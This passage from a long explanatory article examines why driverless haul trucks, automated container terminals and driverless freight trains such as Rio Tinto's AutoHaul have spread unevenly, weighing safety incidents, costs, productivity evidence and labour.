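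Stopping when communications fail can also create a hazard. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped after a communications trailer failed in December 2019. The trucks were still connected to the network but had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact. Workers believed the trucks themselves had lost contact and went to recover them. When workers switched off the last of the disconnected vehicles, its safety bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their last command. The trucks sounded their horns and moved forward as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other stepped out of the way.

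As in the Yokohama accident, the equipment kept following an earlier command after conditions had changed. Staff had also misunderstood why the trucks were stationary. In response, WorkSafe WA said mines should define the states in which people can safely approach a truck, make those states easy to recognise, and assess the risks before letting staff override safety controls.

### Are driverless trucks safer?

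Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that haul-truck incidents at Jimblebar fell by more than 90 percent over the four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), the study they cite for this, also reports a much smaller difference. In its analysis of 998 incidents at a Western Australian mine, staffed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, about 11 percent fewer.

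Both figures can be right, because one measures change across the whole mine over time and the other compares two kinds of truck. But at those average rates, replacing every staffed truck with a driverless one would have cut incidents by only about a tenth, so most of a 90 percent fall must have come from something else, such as better procedures or improvements to both kinds of truck. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the risks instead of eliminating them. The most common hazard was drivers' lack of awareness with staffed trucks and road conditions with driverless ones.

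An incident count also makes little distinction between a damaged truck and an injured driver. In January 2018, lightning made a tyre explode on a driverless truck and wrecked its cab, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 260*. That May, another driverless truck slid on a ramp and rolled onto its side. In August, the driver of a staffed truck lost control on a ramp and died, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. Three incidents don't establish a rate, but they do show the main safety benefit of an empty cab, which is that an accident can't hurt a driver who isn't there, even if the truck has just as many accidents.

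The remaining risk is to people in other vehicles and on foot, whom staffed trucks also endanger. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a loaded truck that pushed a light vehicle backwards for about 40 metres and stopped only when the vehicle's occupants reached the truck driver by radio.

### Why removing the driver pays

Large mines work around the clock, and many in Australia are so remote that workers fly in for a stretch of shifts and live in a camp. A truck running two 12-hour shifts needs two drivers a day. If drivers spend half the year at home, the mine has to employ four per truck, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If each costs A$200,000 a year, including flights and accommodation, the drivers of one truck cost

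4 × A$200,000 = A$800,000 a year.

The pay and roster are round assumptions. KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world's largest single autonomous mine* reports an order worth about A$70 million to convert part of a planned fleet of 96 trucks at Roy Hill. If the order had covered all 96, conversion would have cost about A$730,000 per truck, so the actual figure was higher. If it covered half of them, the cost was about A$1.5 million per truck. Even if radio coverage, a control room and changes to other vehicles doubled this to A$3 million, the savings would cover it in about four years. Controllers' pay would add little if each handled about 25 trucks, as one controller described. Under similarly rough assumptions, the savings from removing London's drivers would not have repaid the cost of conversion even in 30 years.

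A driverless fleet also lets a mine move some jobs off site. Roy Hill's control centre is about 1,100 km away in Perth, according to Global Mining Review's *Epiroc and Hancock Iron Ore reach milestone*, so the controllers don't need flights to the mine or accommodation there.

China has more driverless trucks than any other country, so high wages can't be the whole explanation. Its large coal mines have short, repetitive routes and enough trucks to spread the cost of a control room. Some also use smaller trucks. Tonly's 800-truck order includes a model in the 90-tonne class, while Komatsu's 1,000th driverless truck carries 290 tonnes. The smaller trucks need about three times as many drivers to move the same load, so there are more wages to save per tonne.

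The other gain is working time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite one mine where a drilling rig operator lost about two hours a shift to lunch, half of it spent travelling to the canteen and back. An automated rig keeps working through meals and shift changes. Driverless trucks can too, but a staffed mine can recover some of that time with relief drivers. The extra hours also add little if the trucks spend them queuing for an excavator.

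Most of the public productivity figures come from companies that sell or use these systems. Komatsu says its customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes. Epiroc and Hancock Iron Ore, which operates Roy Hill, reported more than 500 million tonnes there in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). These totals show that the trucks can work at scale, but not whether they move more than staffed trucks would. Australian Mining Review's *Epiroc's cutting edge automation solution to drive efficiency at Roy Hill mine* reports that driverless trucks outperformed conventional ones, but gives no figure. According to Pitts, Vale has a target of moving about 7 percent more material at Salobo, its copper mine in Brazil.

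### Where haulage automation still struggles

Mixed fleets are difficult to automate because manufacturers often design their systems around their own trucks. The Salobo mine runs 19 Komatsu trucks without drivers, while its Caterpillar trucks still have drivers. To automate the whole fleet, the mine must buy a second system, standardise on one make, or find a supplier that can automate both.

Roy Hill chose a system that works on trucks from different manufacturers, but the conversion took longer than planned. KHL expected it to run until 2024, and Epiroc announced in January 2026 that the conversion of 78 trucks was complete. Mixing driverless and staffed trucks also keeps the kind of interaction that caused the most common incidents in Western Australia.

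Small pits have fewer trucks over which to spread the cost of the network, control room and specialist staff. Where the layout changes often, staff also have to survey and map the roads more often, and they could introduce an error each time. The Department of Mines and Petroleum considers automation best suited to bulk mining, where operations are large and continuous, and warns that geologically complex deposits may be harder to automate. But the minimum practical size for an automated mine may be falling. At Havana Pit, a gold mine in Western Australia, EACON converted six existing trucks and has progressed from day shifts to night shifts.

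Satellite positioning doesn't work underground, and there is little room to pass or escape. Automation is common in underground mines, but much of it consists of semi-autonomous loaders that do only part of their work without human control. The developers of Viscaria, a planned copper mine in northern Sweden, are designing its production areas and vehicle routes for automation from the start, as the builders of most GoA4 metro lines did. They expect the first machines in 2027 and plan to begin production in 2028.

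## Why are most container terminals only partly automated?

Most container terminals still employ drivers and crane operators, and even the most automated ones need people to unfasten the containers on arriving ships. Yet a terminal looks even easier to automate than a mine, because it has a fence and a single operator, and its vehicles carry boxes of a few standard sizes over flat, paved ground. Automation works best in the middle of a terminal, where the operator owns all the equipment, and less well at the edges, where containers pass to and from other companies' ships and trucks. Cost matters too, because many terminals pay people to do jobs that machines have done elsewhere for decades.

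### From ship to gate

A large ship carries containers stacked up to eleven high on deck and nine high below it, according to Identec Solutions, a supplier of terminal technology. Devices called twist locks connect each container on deck to the one below, and steel bars brace the stacks. Before unloading, workers called lashers go aboard to open the locks and remove the bars. They still do almost all of this by hand, in narrow gaps between the stacks and with fittings that vary from ship to ship.

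A quay crane then lifts each container ashore. The ship moves with the water and tilts as its load changes, while the container swings on the crane's cables. Software can control much of the movement, but a person usually handles the part nearest the ship. GAO's *U.S. Ports Have Adopted Some Automation Technologies and Report Varied Effects* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, classes equipment as semi-automated if somebody has to guide the container through the "final inches", from the cab or an office. Once the container is ashore, workers remove any twist locks still attached to its corners.

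Next, a vehicle takes the container from the quay to the storage yard. In most terminals a person drives it, but in others automated guided vehicles follow routes set by central software. People may not enter the area where these vehicles operate while they are moving. One terminal in Rotterdam began automating in the early 1990s, well before the first driverless mining trucks.

The yard is the easiest place to automate. Stacking cranes run on rails above long blocks of containers, usually at right angles to the quay. Vehicles serving the ship use one end of each block and road trucks use the other, so nobody needs to enter the stacks. The rails fix the crane's path, the containers move only when a crane moves them, and the software records where each one is.

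Loading containers onto road trucks is hard to automate because trailers differ, drivers don't park in exactly the same place, and a driver may be standing next to the truck. The crane has to lower a container that can weigh 30 tonnes onto the trailer's locking pins, so at many terminals a remote operator takes over for the final descent. Loading trains can also require a person. Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal, which has used automated vehicles for more than 20 years, commissioned remote-controlled cranes for its rail terminal only in August 2026, according to Port Strategy's *Container & Cargo Handling*.

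Terminals usually automate their gates first, because this costs relatively little and can use existing infrastructure. Cameras read the container's number and a radio tag identifies the truck, though a clerk may still check the details from an office. GAO found automated gates at every port it examined, but much less automation closer to the ship.

| Equipment, as of June 2023 | 10 largest US ports | 10 large foreign ports |
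|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | 10 | 10 |
| Automated yard cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Automated guided vehicles | 1 | 7 |
| Automated straddle carriers, which both carry and stack containers | 1 | 0 |
| Remotely operated quay cranes | 0 | 6 |

These figures overstate how common the equipment is, because GAO counted a port as having it if even one terminal did. GAO also chose the foreign ports from among the world's busiest.

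### How many terminals are automated

The port economists Notteboom, Pallis and Rodrigue call a terminal semi-automated if it has automated one stage, usually stacking in the yard, and fully automated if it has also automated transport between the quay and the yard. They call it "completely automated" if its quay cranes are also automated or remotely controlled, so people in an office may still operate every quay crane.

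The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF, 2025) objects to the phrase "fully automated ports" because it could lead people to underestimate how much work dockworkers will still do. As a group of unions, the federation has a stake in the debate, but its objection is right. By the economists' definition, a fully automated terminal can still have an operator in the cab of every quay crane and lashers on every ship.

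In 2025, 76 of about 850 main container terminals had some automated equipment, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*. They made up 9 percent of terminals but almost 15 percent of the total area, because automated terminals tend to be large. Fifty of the 76 were semi-automated. Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* counts 16 fully automated and 10 completely automated terminals.

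The number of automated terminals is growing. A 2021 study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, counted 53, according to the shipping magazine Hansa (2021). Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* reports that fully automated terminals have grown fastest since then.

China says it has 30 automated container terminals and another 30 for other cargo such as coal and ore (Xinhua, *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput*, 2026). If it counts them the way the economists do, it has about two-fifths of the world's automated container terminals. At Mawan in Shenzhen, one of the newer ones, driverless trucks carry the containers while people operate the quay cranes remotely (the Chinese news site ifeng, *中国拥有60个自动化码头全球第一*, 2026). The United States has three fully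 automated terminals, two in Los Angeles and one in Long Beach (CBS News).

### Do automated terminals work faster?

Terminals usually measure productivity in moves per hour, the number of containers a quay crane loads or unloads in an hour. The International Transport Forum concluded in 2021 that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts". It found that a port's size, location and specialisation mattered more than automation.

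A survey by the consultancy McKinsey was less favourable still. Port companies had expected automation to raise productivity by 10 to 35 percent, but productivity fell by 7 to 15 percent (King, 2019). An executive at a global port operator told McKinsey that quay cranes' moves per hour averaged in the low 20s at fully automated terminals and in the high 30s at many conventional ones. That gap is much larger than the survey's average and is one person's account, so it's probably not typical.

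GAO found too few studies published since 2018 to draw broad conclusions and could not get performance data, so its findings on performance rest on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators and other organisations. Their accounts disagreed. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another said automation had helped make its terminal the most productive in the United States and double its capacity, although the new equipment broke down more often.

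More recent evidence hasn't settled whether automated terminals are more productive. Majoral and Saurí also found no evidence that they are, according to CIMNE's *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023). A Chinese transport official said in June 2026 that Yangshan Phase IV in Shanghai, the world's largest automated container terminal, was more than 10 percent more efficient than conventional terminals, as 中国网's *中国发布丨我国已经建成自动化码头60座 设备控制系统等打破国外技术垄断* (2026) reports. At Qingdao, ifeng says, each quay crane can handle 61 containers an hour, more than twice the conventional rate. This looks like a record rather than a normal average, but it shows that an automated terminal need not be slow.

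A terminal can be fast without full automation. Barcelona's semi-automated BEST terminal makes more than 40 moves per crane per hour, according to *The past, the present and especially the future of automation* in PierNext, a publication of the city's port.

Automation can have other benefits. Notteboom and colleagues report that it has come closest to meeting early adopters' expectations on safety and on handling more traffic in a limited space, although the International Transport Forum found little solid data on safety. Automated cranes save space because they can stack containers closer together. A 2022 study paid for by the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers at US West Coast ports, reported higher throughput and capacity at two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. However, a rebuilt terminal may also handle more cargo because of its new layout and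 equipment.

Automation doesn't always benefit truck drivers. In November 2026, container hauliers complained of daily faults and long waits at Rotterdam's terminals, according to Transport Online's *Containervervoerders slaan alarm over Rotterdamse haven* (2026). They also blamed a shortage of terminal capacity, so automation may be only part of the problem.

### Why labour costs can fall while cranes slow down

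Each container has to pass through every stage, so the slowest stage limits how many containers the terminal can handle. If vehicles bring containers to a quay crane late, the crane has to wait, however fast it can lift. Automating the vehicles saves drivers' wages, but the crane moves more containers per hour only if the automated vehicles arrive more reliably.

Automated terminals may not perform as well as their designers expect. A driver can go around a stopped vehicle or help sort out a misplaced container, but automated equipment often has to wait for someone to intervene. Rain and fog can also obscure its cameras and sensors when a person in the cab could still see. *Applying new technologies in an existing automated terminal*, a paper by the terminal design company TBA Group, acknowledges that the company's automated designs exceed 35 moves an hour at peak times in simulation but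 often perform worse once the terminals open.

The effect on labour costs depends on the crew. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* assumes that each conventional quay crane has eight truck drivers, four people directing traffic beneath it, two crane operators and a signaller. Suppose each of these 15 people costs $100 an hour and the crane makes 30 moves an hour. If automation removes the eight drivers but slows the crane by a tenth, the labour cost of each move changes as follows:

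Conventional: 15 × $100 / 30 = $50

Automated: 7 × $100 / 27 ≈ $26

The cost almost halves even though the crane is slower. The hourly cost and crane speeds are assumed round numbers, and the calculation leaves out the technicians and control-room staff that automation requires. McKinsey's survey found a smaller fall of 15 to 35 percent in total operating costs, which also include energy and maintenance.

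The shipping company may be worse off. With four cranes working, a ship that needs 3,000 moves would spend almost 28 hours at the quay instead of 25, and the terminal keeps the savings on wages unless it lowers its prices.

### When the investment pays

Automated equipment costs more to buy, so a terminal needs to handle enough containers to spread the cost. One organisation told GAO that the minimum was 2.5 to 3 million TEU (20-foot container equivalents) a year. Several US ports and terminal operators said it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the investment, by which time the equipment might need replacing.

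The labour example above gives a similar result, with automation saving about $24 per move. If the average container counts as 1.7 TEU, a terminal handling 2.5 million TEU makes about 1.5 million moves a year. The table is based on automation costing $500 million more than conventional equipment at this terminal and $300 million more at a smaller one, where the software and control room cost almost as much.

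| TEU a year | Labour cost per person-hour | Extra investment | Annual saving | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $100 | $500 million | $35 million | 14 |
| 1 million | $100 | $300 million | $14 million | 21 |
| 2.5 million | $25 | $500 million | $9 million | 57 |

Interest would make all three periods longer. China has built more automated terminals than any other country, although the last row suggests that a country with low wages has little reason to automate. As in mining, wages can't be the whole explanation. Chinese ports handle enormous volumes, they can buy domestic equipment, and the government wants more than 90 automated terminals of all kinds by 2030. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by ifeng, also points to the absence of independent unions that could slow or stop automation. On the US East Coast, the dockworkers' contract reportedly allows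 some automated equipment only if paid jobs accompany it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025).

Steady traffic matters as well as volume. A terminal can hire fewer dockworkers on a quiet day, but automated cranes cost almost as much idle as working. The International Transport Forum therefore considered automation less suitable for transhipment ports, which move containers from one ship to another, because shipping companies can easily take that business elsewhere. But several of the organisations GAO interviewed thought such ports were more suitable, and officials in Singapore said transhipment was a key reason for automating there. Transhipment makes automation technically easier because it avoids the awkward handover to road trucks. The investment is riskier if the traffic might leave, though Singapore has enough traffic to take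 that risk.

As with metros, a new site is much easier to automate than a working one. APM Terminals built its automated Maasvlakte II terminal on an extension of Rotterdam's port, and the first ship arrived in December 2014, according to Fortune (2015). The operator didn't have to keep an old terminal running on the same ground.

An operator that converts a working terminal loses part of its capacity while builders replace the equipment, and has to run two systems side by side. One US operator told GAO that it spent 10 years turning its conventional terminals into a single automated one, and had to shut down for part of that time. GAO doesn't name the terminal, but the description fits Long Beach. Another operator automated only because it had acquired undeveloped land next door. It said rebuilding its existing terminal would have cost too much.

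Driverless trucks could make converting a terminal cheaper. They resemble the trucks that terminals already use, so an operator can introduce them gradually, with fewer changes to the ground and layout than automated guided vehicles usually need. The Chinese company Westwell has supplied some to Felixstowe, Britain's busiest container port, which opened long before such vehicles existed.

### Is a closed site enough?

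On 8 October 2025, lashers in Rotterdam went on strike for higher pay. Their union, FNV, said that no container ship could be loaded or unloaded without them, according to Maritime Professional's *Harbor Pilots Protest Pension Reforms, Rotterdam Port Container Traffic Disrupted* (2025). The shipping company Maersk (2025) reported delays and interruptions at all the port's major terminals, including Maasvlakte II. The lashers were ordered back to work and returned on 13 October, but the strike had left a backlog of ships.

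The terminal operator Hutchison Ports said the strike did not affect its handling of barges, trains and trucks, which need no lashing, according to Axxess International's *Rotterdam Labor Dispute Causes Renewed Port Delays Across Northern Europe* (2025). Fences and automated vehicles had not changed the work on board the ships.

A mine operator controls both the entrance to its site and the vehicles inside. A terminal operator can refuse entry to ships and road trucks, but it can't redesign them, and the terminal exists to serve them.

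At most semi-automated terminals, people still drive containers between the quay and the yard, even though this area is closed to the public and machines have done the same job in Rotterdam since the 1990s. More than 750 other terminals are also fenced and gated but have no automated equipment. A closed site makes automation possible, but the operator must also expect enough savings to justify the cost and disruption.

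Changes to ships may eventually make lashing unnecessary. In the third quarter of 2026, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai delivered a 13,000-TEU ship that needs no manual lashing to the French company CMA CGM, according to *Widespread container securing system innovation* (Bylett, 2026). The vertical guides that normally hold containers below deck extend above it, and a separate system secures the containers outside the guides. A terminal could do without lashers only if every ship that called there had such a system, and shipping companies often keep their ships for more than 20 years. The Chinese shipping company COSCO is testing lashing robots instead.

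## Why do mainline trains still have drivers, and why did one freight railway remove them?

Mainline trains still have drivers largely because people, vehicles and animals can get onto the track, and because several companies would have to agree on what replaces the driver and pay for it. The mining company Rio Tinto removed the drivers from its iron-ore trains in Western Australia. It owned the whole railway, carried no passengers, and stood to gain a lot from keeping its trains moving.

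### What makes mainline track harder than a metro

A mainline railway shares some of a metro's advantages, since the rails fix the route and signalling normally keeps trains apart. But *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues) lists difficulties on regional lines that metros mostly avoid, including ageing infrastructure, freight and passenger trains on the same track, no barrier beside the line, and frequent unprotected level crossings.

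Level crossings bring road traffic onto the railway. Australia has almost 11,000 in use, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Review of level crossing collisions involving trains and heavy road vehicles*. The bureau says that crossings depend on road drivers noticing them, and that drivers are certain to fail sometimes. Hughes (2022), in *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*, counts 244 collisions and 5,843 near misses at Australian crossings over five years.

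Between crossings, people and animals can walk onto an unfenced line almost anywhere. A metro can suspend unattended trains when somebody is on the track, but a mainline railway often has no way to detect them.

Signalling also varies. Some lines have no automatic train protection (ATP) or only partial ATP, and others rely heavily on staff following procedures. On the single-track Mount Isa line in Queensland, controllers authorise only one train at a time to enter each section. ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* (2026) describes a freight train that stopped more than 300 m short of where it should have, leaving its rear wagons in the path of another train, which hit them. Automatic driving alone would not have prevented this, because the software would have needed data showing that the wagons were there.

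A metro operator can equip its whole fleet at once, but on a main line the track may belong to one organisation and the trains to a dozen others, with equipment from many suppliers. Gurnik and colleagues report that connecting all this equipment remains one of the main barriers to removing the driver. One company may also bear the costs while others get the savings. For example, the track owner might have to pay for sensors at crossings while the train companies save on drivers' wages.

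A mainline train can also break down many kilometres from the nearest staff, while a metro train is rarely more than a few minutes from a station. A driver on board can inspect the train, deal with simple faults and perhaps bring it slowly to a station.

### Why a driver often can't stop in time

Steel wheels grip rails much less than tyres grip a dry road, so trains need a long distance to stop. At a steady rate of braking, the distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. For a passenger train travelling at 160 km/h (44.44 metres per second) and braking at 0.7 m/s², this gives

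44.44² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,400 m.

A truck travelling at 105 km/h (29.17 metres per second) and braking at 4 m/s² needs only

29.17² / (2 × 4) ≈ 106 m.

The braking rates are assumptions, and both vehicles would need further to stop in slippery conditions.

| Vehicle and speed | Assumed braking rate | Braking distance | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at 105 km/h | 4 m/s² | 106 m | 7 seconds |
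| Train at 40 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | 90 m | 16 seconds |
| Train at 60 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | 200 m | 24 seconds |
| Train at 160 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | 1,400 m | 63 seconds |

If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the truck travels another 44 m before braking and the fast train another 67 m. This delay accounts for almost a third of the truck's total stopping distance but less than a twentieth of the train's. A machine that reacts instantly would therefore help a truck much more than a train.

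A train driver often can't see 1,400 m of track, because of curves, bridges, darkness or fog. Even on a straight line in daylight, a car may drive onto a crossing when the train is only 300 m away. Hughes, an engineer at Rio Tinto, says drivers try to intervene in such cases but are "rarely successful".

With or without a driver, railway safety therefore depends mainly on keeping the track clear and signalling trains to stop long before a driver could see why. Having a driver watch the track still has some value, because the driver can brake to make a collision less severe, sound the horn to give people a chance to get clear, and report damage before the next train arrives. At low speeds, the driver can often stop in time.

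### How far Europe has got

Gurnik and colleagues say that GoA2, in which a driver still watches the track, is already widely deployed. Since 2023, the European Union's technical rules have included a common specification for mainline GoA2 so that trains and track equipment from different suppliers can work together. A GoA2 driver has much less to do but must stay alert.

GoA3 and GoA4 are still at the trial stage on European main lines. Much of the work is part of R2DATO, a project of Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. According to Europe's Rail, the project began in December 2022 with 77 partners and a budget of €160.8 million, and aims to make fully driverless trains possible by 2030.

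The European Train Control System (ETCS) doesn't handle obstacles, so the project's engineers have put a layer of software between it and the automation, as Gurnik and colleagues explain. This lets the train react to an obstacle without any change to the core of ETCS. The train also needs a more accurate position than ETCS may provide, so it combines satellite positioning with motion sensors. A remote driver can take over if the automation can't handle a situation.

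### A driverless train with a driver

The best-known test train is EDITA, a small diesel railcar that the Czech signalling company AŽD rebuilt from a 1976 model. It runs on a 24 km rural line with level crossings between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. Trains stopped using the line in 2010, and AŽD bought it six years later, according to *Czech driverless train hits open track*, an AFP report in Digital Journal. AŽD has invested about $15 million in the project, a third of it from the EU.

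Each end of the EDITA railcar has two cameras with different focal lengths, two lidars and an infrared camera (Kampík, *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic*, 2026). Software uses these sensors to recognise obstacles on the track. EDITA has no passenger seats, so passengers ride in a trailer car, where they can watch the sensor images on screens (Railvolution, *AŽD's autonomous train runs with passengers*, 2025).

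A separate system on the line also scans the danger zone at a level crossing. It detects an obstacle in under 0.6 seconds, and the signalling automatically imposes a 10 km/h speed limit before the crossing. Kampík, who works for AŽD, says this allows a response up to 12 seconds earlier than with traditional systems. At 60 km/h, a train covers 200 m in that time, which is about its braking distance in the table above. A sensor at the crossing can warn a train that is still too far away to see the obstacle, so it is more useful on a fast line than better cameras on the train.

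From April to early October 2025, EDITA covered more than 3,000 km with passengers at up to 60 km/h. AŽD reports that it stopped for animals, including a herd of sheep, and for a car that ignored a crossing signal, and that its software and controls had no technical malfunctions. This is encouraging, but about 125 trips along the line, all at modest speed, are far too few to show how often the system would miss a person or a car.

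EDITA still carries a driver because Czech law requires one. Czech Parliament's *Zákon, kterým se mění zákon č. 266/1994 Sb., o dráhách* (2019), an amendment to the railway act, waives certain duties that assume a driver, but only for automatic trains on a "special railway", which covers metros. EDITA's driver monitors the systems, operates the doors and regularly presses a button to confirm he is alert. On the first passenger trip, he forgot to press it while explaining the train to reporters, and the train stopped automatically, according to Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways*.

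AŽD's managers want to turn a second line, between Čížkovice and Obrnice, into a fully autonomous railway with daily service by 2030. That seems possible if the law changes. Driverless trains across Europe's main lines by the same year seem much less likely, because the specifications for GoA3 and GoA4 are still incomplete, as Gurnik and colleagues acknowledge.

### Empty trains first

Several other European projects have started with trains that carry no passengers. In September 2025, staff at a control centre in Utrecht operated a Dutch train 120 km away, on a line between Enschede and Hengelo. During the demonstration, the train also ran at GoA4 and detected buffer stops, vehicles and test dummies, Europe's Rail reports. The project then tested automatic stabling (parking a train between services) with a converted passenger train on an operational railway (Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026)).

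In Germany, Siemens Mobility and the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, have tested a train that checks its own equipment and drives itself from the depot to the station where its service begins. They presented the results in September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). These trips are a good place to start because they are usually slow, so the train can stop within a short distance, and they carry no passengers who would need evacuating if it broke down. Automating them could also spare a driver a long trip to a depot to move an empty train.

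Italian engineers tested automatic driving, remote driving and obstacle detection at Bologna San Donato in February and March 2026, using a passenger train with GoA4 equipment. FS News, published by Italy's state railway group, reports that the tests took place in a controlled environment at a test facility. The tests provide evidence that the equipment works, but little evidence of how well it would work on an ordinary line.

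Russia may be further ahead. *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (2026), from the state news outlet Sputnik, describes a Lastochka passenger train running in Moscow with no driver in the cab, though the train could still be GoA3, with an attendant in the carriages. Xinhua's *China's mountainous Chongqing debuts driverless urban rail express line* (2026) reports that the city opened the first section of its first fully automated urban express line in November 2026. This extends driverless operation to express services, but the line is urban, not mainline.

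AŽD developer Michal Novák told AFP in 2025 that he knew of only one other project in such an open landscape, in Australia.

### How AutoHaul works

The AutoHaul system drives Rio Tinto's ore trains across the Pilbara, a hot and thinly populated region of Western Australia. The railway links 16 mines to coastal ports. A typical loaded train is about 2.4 km long and weighs 28,000 tonnes. The network had about 1,700 km of track when AutoHaul started, and an extension to the Gudai-Darri mine later brought it to 1,866 km, according to RailAdvent.

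A driver prepares each train for the main line, switches it to automatic operation, climbs down and activates the system from outside the cab. Controllers in Perth, 1,500 km away, then dispatch the train. Software controls acceleration and braking, while ETCS enforces the limits. Blue roof lights show that the train is in automatic mode, and red and green lights by the steps show ground staff whether they can board safely. The mine workers who approached two stationary haul trucks in 2019 did not have such a clear signal.

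Rio Tinto upgraded all the level crossings. The active ones, which warn road users when a train is coming, have flashing lights, barriers, cameras and lasers that detect obstacles. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, reports 42 of these, and there were 47 by 2022. If something blocks a crossing, the signalling shortens how far the approaching train may travel, so that it stops before the crossing. Once the crossing is clear, the train gets permission to continue.

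By 2022, there had been no case in which a collision would certainly have happened without this equipment, but Hughes describes several occasions when it intervened. In one, a truck stayed on a crossing too long and the train stopped about 55 m away. In another, the system made an emergency intervention after a vehicle drove around the barriers. Dust, wildlife, vegetation and sunlight make detection harder. Neither the system nor a driver could prevent a collision if a vehicle entered the crossing at the same moment as the train, because a loaded train needs more than 700 m to stop.

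Without a driver, the railway also needs a way to detect collisions, because a heavy ore train might hit a car in the desert without derailing. Each locomotive has an impact detector and a video recorder, and controllers review the images before deciding whether the train can go on. Trackside equipment detects overheating wheel bearings and loose parts dragging under the train. A dragging part stops the train automatically, while a hot bearing limits it to 40 km/h until the next defined stopping point.

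The driver's use of the horn was harder to replace. Track workers can rely on a driver to sound it as a train approaches, but an unattended train needs a signal showing where they are. According to ONRSR, the national rail safety regulator, Rio Tinto has been developing transponders that workers can place on the track to make a passing train sound its horn and flash its lights.

People still do much of the work. In 2019, drivers operated trains at the ports and coastal yards, took them through the loading stations at two mines, and drove the extra locomotives that pushed trains up steep slopes. Rio Tinto also stationed former drivers around the network in rapid-response teams. If a train stops on the main line, they check it, make minor repairs, and restart the automation or drive the train themselves. Rio Tinto said it did not expect automation to cause any redundancies in 2019.

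### A decade of work and a rising budget

Rio Tinto's Shaun Robertson described the project's history in a 2019 interview with the railway journalist Jackson. The company had considered automation since the 1990s and began studies in 2006. It paused the project during the 2009–10 downturn, completed a full feasibility study in 2011, and then consulted its staff and their unions.

Engineers next had to convert 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons to electronically controlled brakes while the railway was running at full capacity. They installed the new signalling on top of the old, with a switch in the cab that let drivers use either. Ordinary trains could therefore keep running while engineers tested the new system, which avoided much of the disruption that makes working metros and container terminals hard to convert.

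In 2017, Rio Tinto's trains drove themselves with drivers on board to supervise. According to Mining Technology, a train then completed a trial of about 100 km with nobody on board, in the presence of the regulator's representatives. Mining Connection's *Rio Tinto Granted Accreditation for AutoHaul® Project by Australia's National Rail Regulator* (2018) reported that the regulator accredited AutoHaul on 16 May 2018 and that Rio Tinto introduced unattended trains in phases. The first loaded driverless train ran 280 km to the port of Cape Lambert in July 2018. By February 2019, 51 of the railway's 57 trains were running unattended. The other six were too close to retirement to be worth converting.

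The project suffered several delays after its launch in 2012, according to Safe to Work. Flannery gave its value as US$518 million, but by 2019 Rio Tinto put the cost at $940 million.

### Why it paid

Drivers' wages alone would hardly have justified that investment. Suppose each of the 51 automated trains had needed four drivers, as in the earlier example of a mine's haul trucks, and each driver cost $150,000 a year. Removing them all would save

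51 × 4 × $150,000 ≈ $31 million a year.

At that rate, the company would need about 30 years to recover $940 million, even without interest. The real saving was probably smaller, because the railway still employs drivers at the ports and in the response teams.

Extra capacity could be worth much more. Rio Tinto expected to produce at least 320 million tonnes of ore in 2019. If AutoHaul let the railway carry just 1 percent more, and each extra tonne earned a profit of $50, the gain would be

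3.2 million × $50 = $160 million a year,

enough to recover the cost in about six years. The driver's cost and the profit per tonne are assumptions, and the second calculation holds only if the mines and ports can handle the extra ore.

A gain of 1 percent is plausible because driver changes took time. The longest round trips cover about 1,000 km and last around 36 hours, so with 12-hour shifts they would need at least two driver changes. If each change stopped the train for half an hour, avoiding both would shorten the trip by almost 3 percent. Driver changes were also dangerous because crews had to be driven to and from remote parts of the railway. Robertson told Jackson that ending these drives brought the biggest safety improvement. According to Rio Tinto, they had totaled almost 1.5 million km a year.

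Automatic trains also have more consistent journey times. On one section that takes about 25 minutes, times used to vary by 5 minutes either way depending on the driver, but with AutoHaul they vary by 30 seconds. This helps on single track, where a train that reaches a passing loop late delays the one waiting for it.

These results come from the company, and Robertson called the payback "very attractive" without giving a figure. Total output doesn't show whether automation paid off either. Rio Tinto expected to produce slightly less ore in 2019 than it had shipped in 2018, which it attributed to problems at its Brockman mines.

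### Collisions with and without drivers

By 2022, AutoHaul trains had travelled more than 30 million km. The most serious collision happened on 13 May 2024, when a driverless train hit stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha, damaging three locomotives and 22 wagons. Rio Tinto said nobody was hurt or in the immediate vicinity, but the Mining and Energy Union said five people had been working on the stationary equipment further down the line (OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*).

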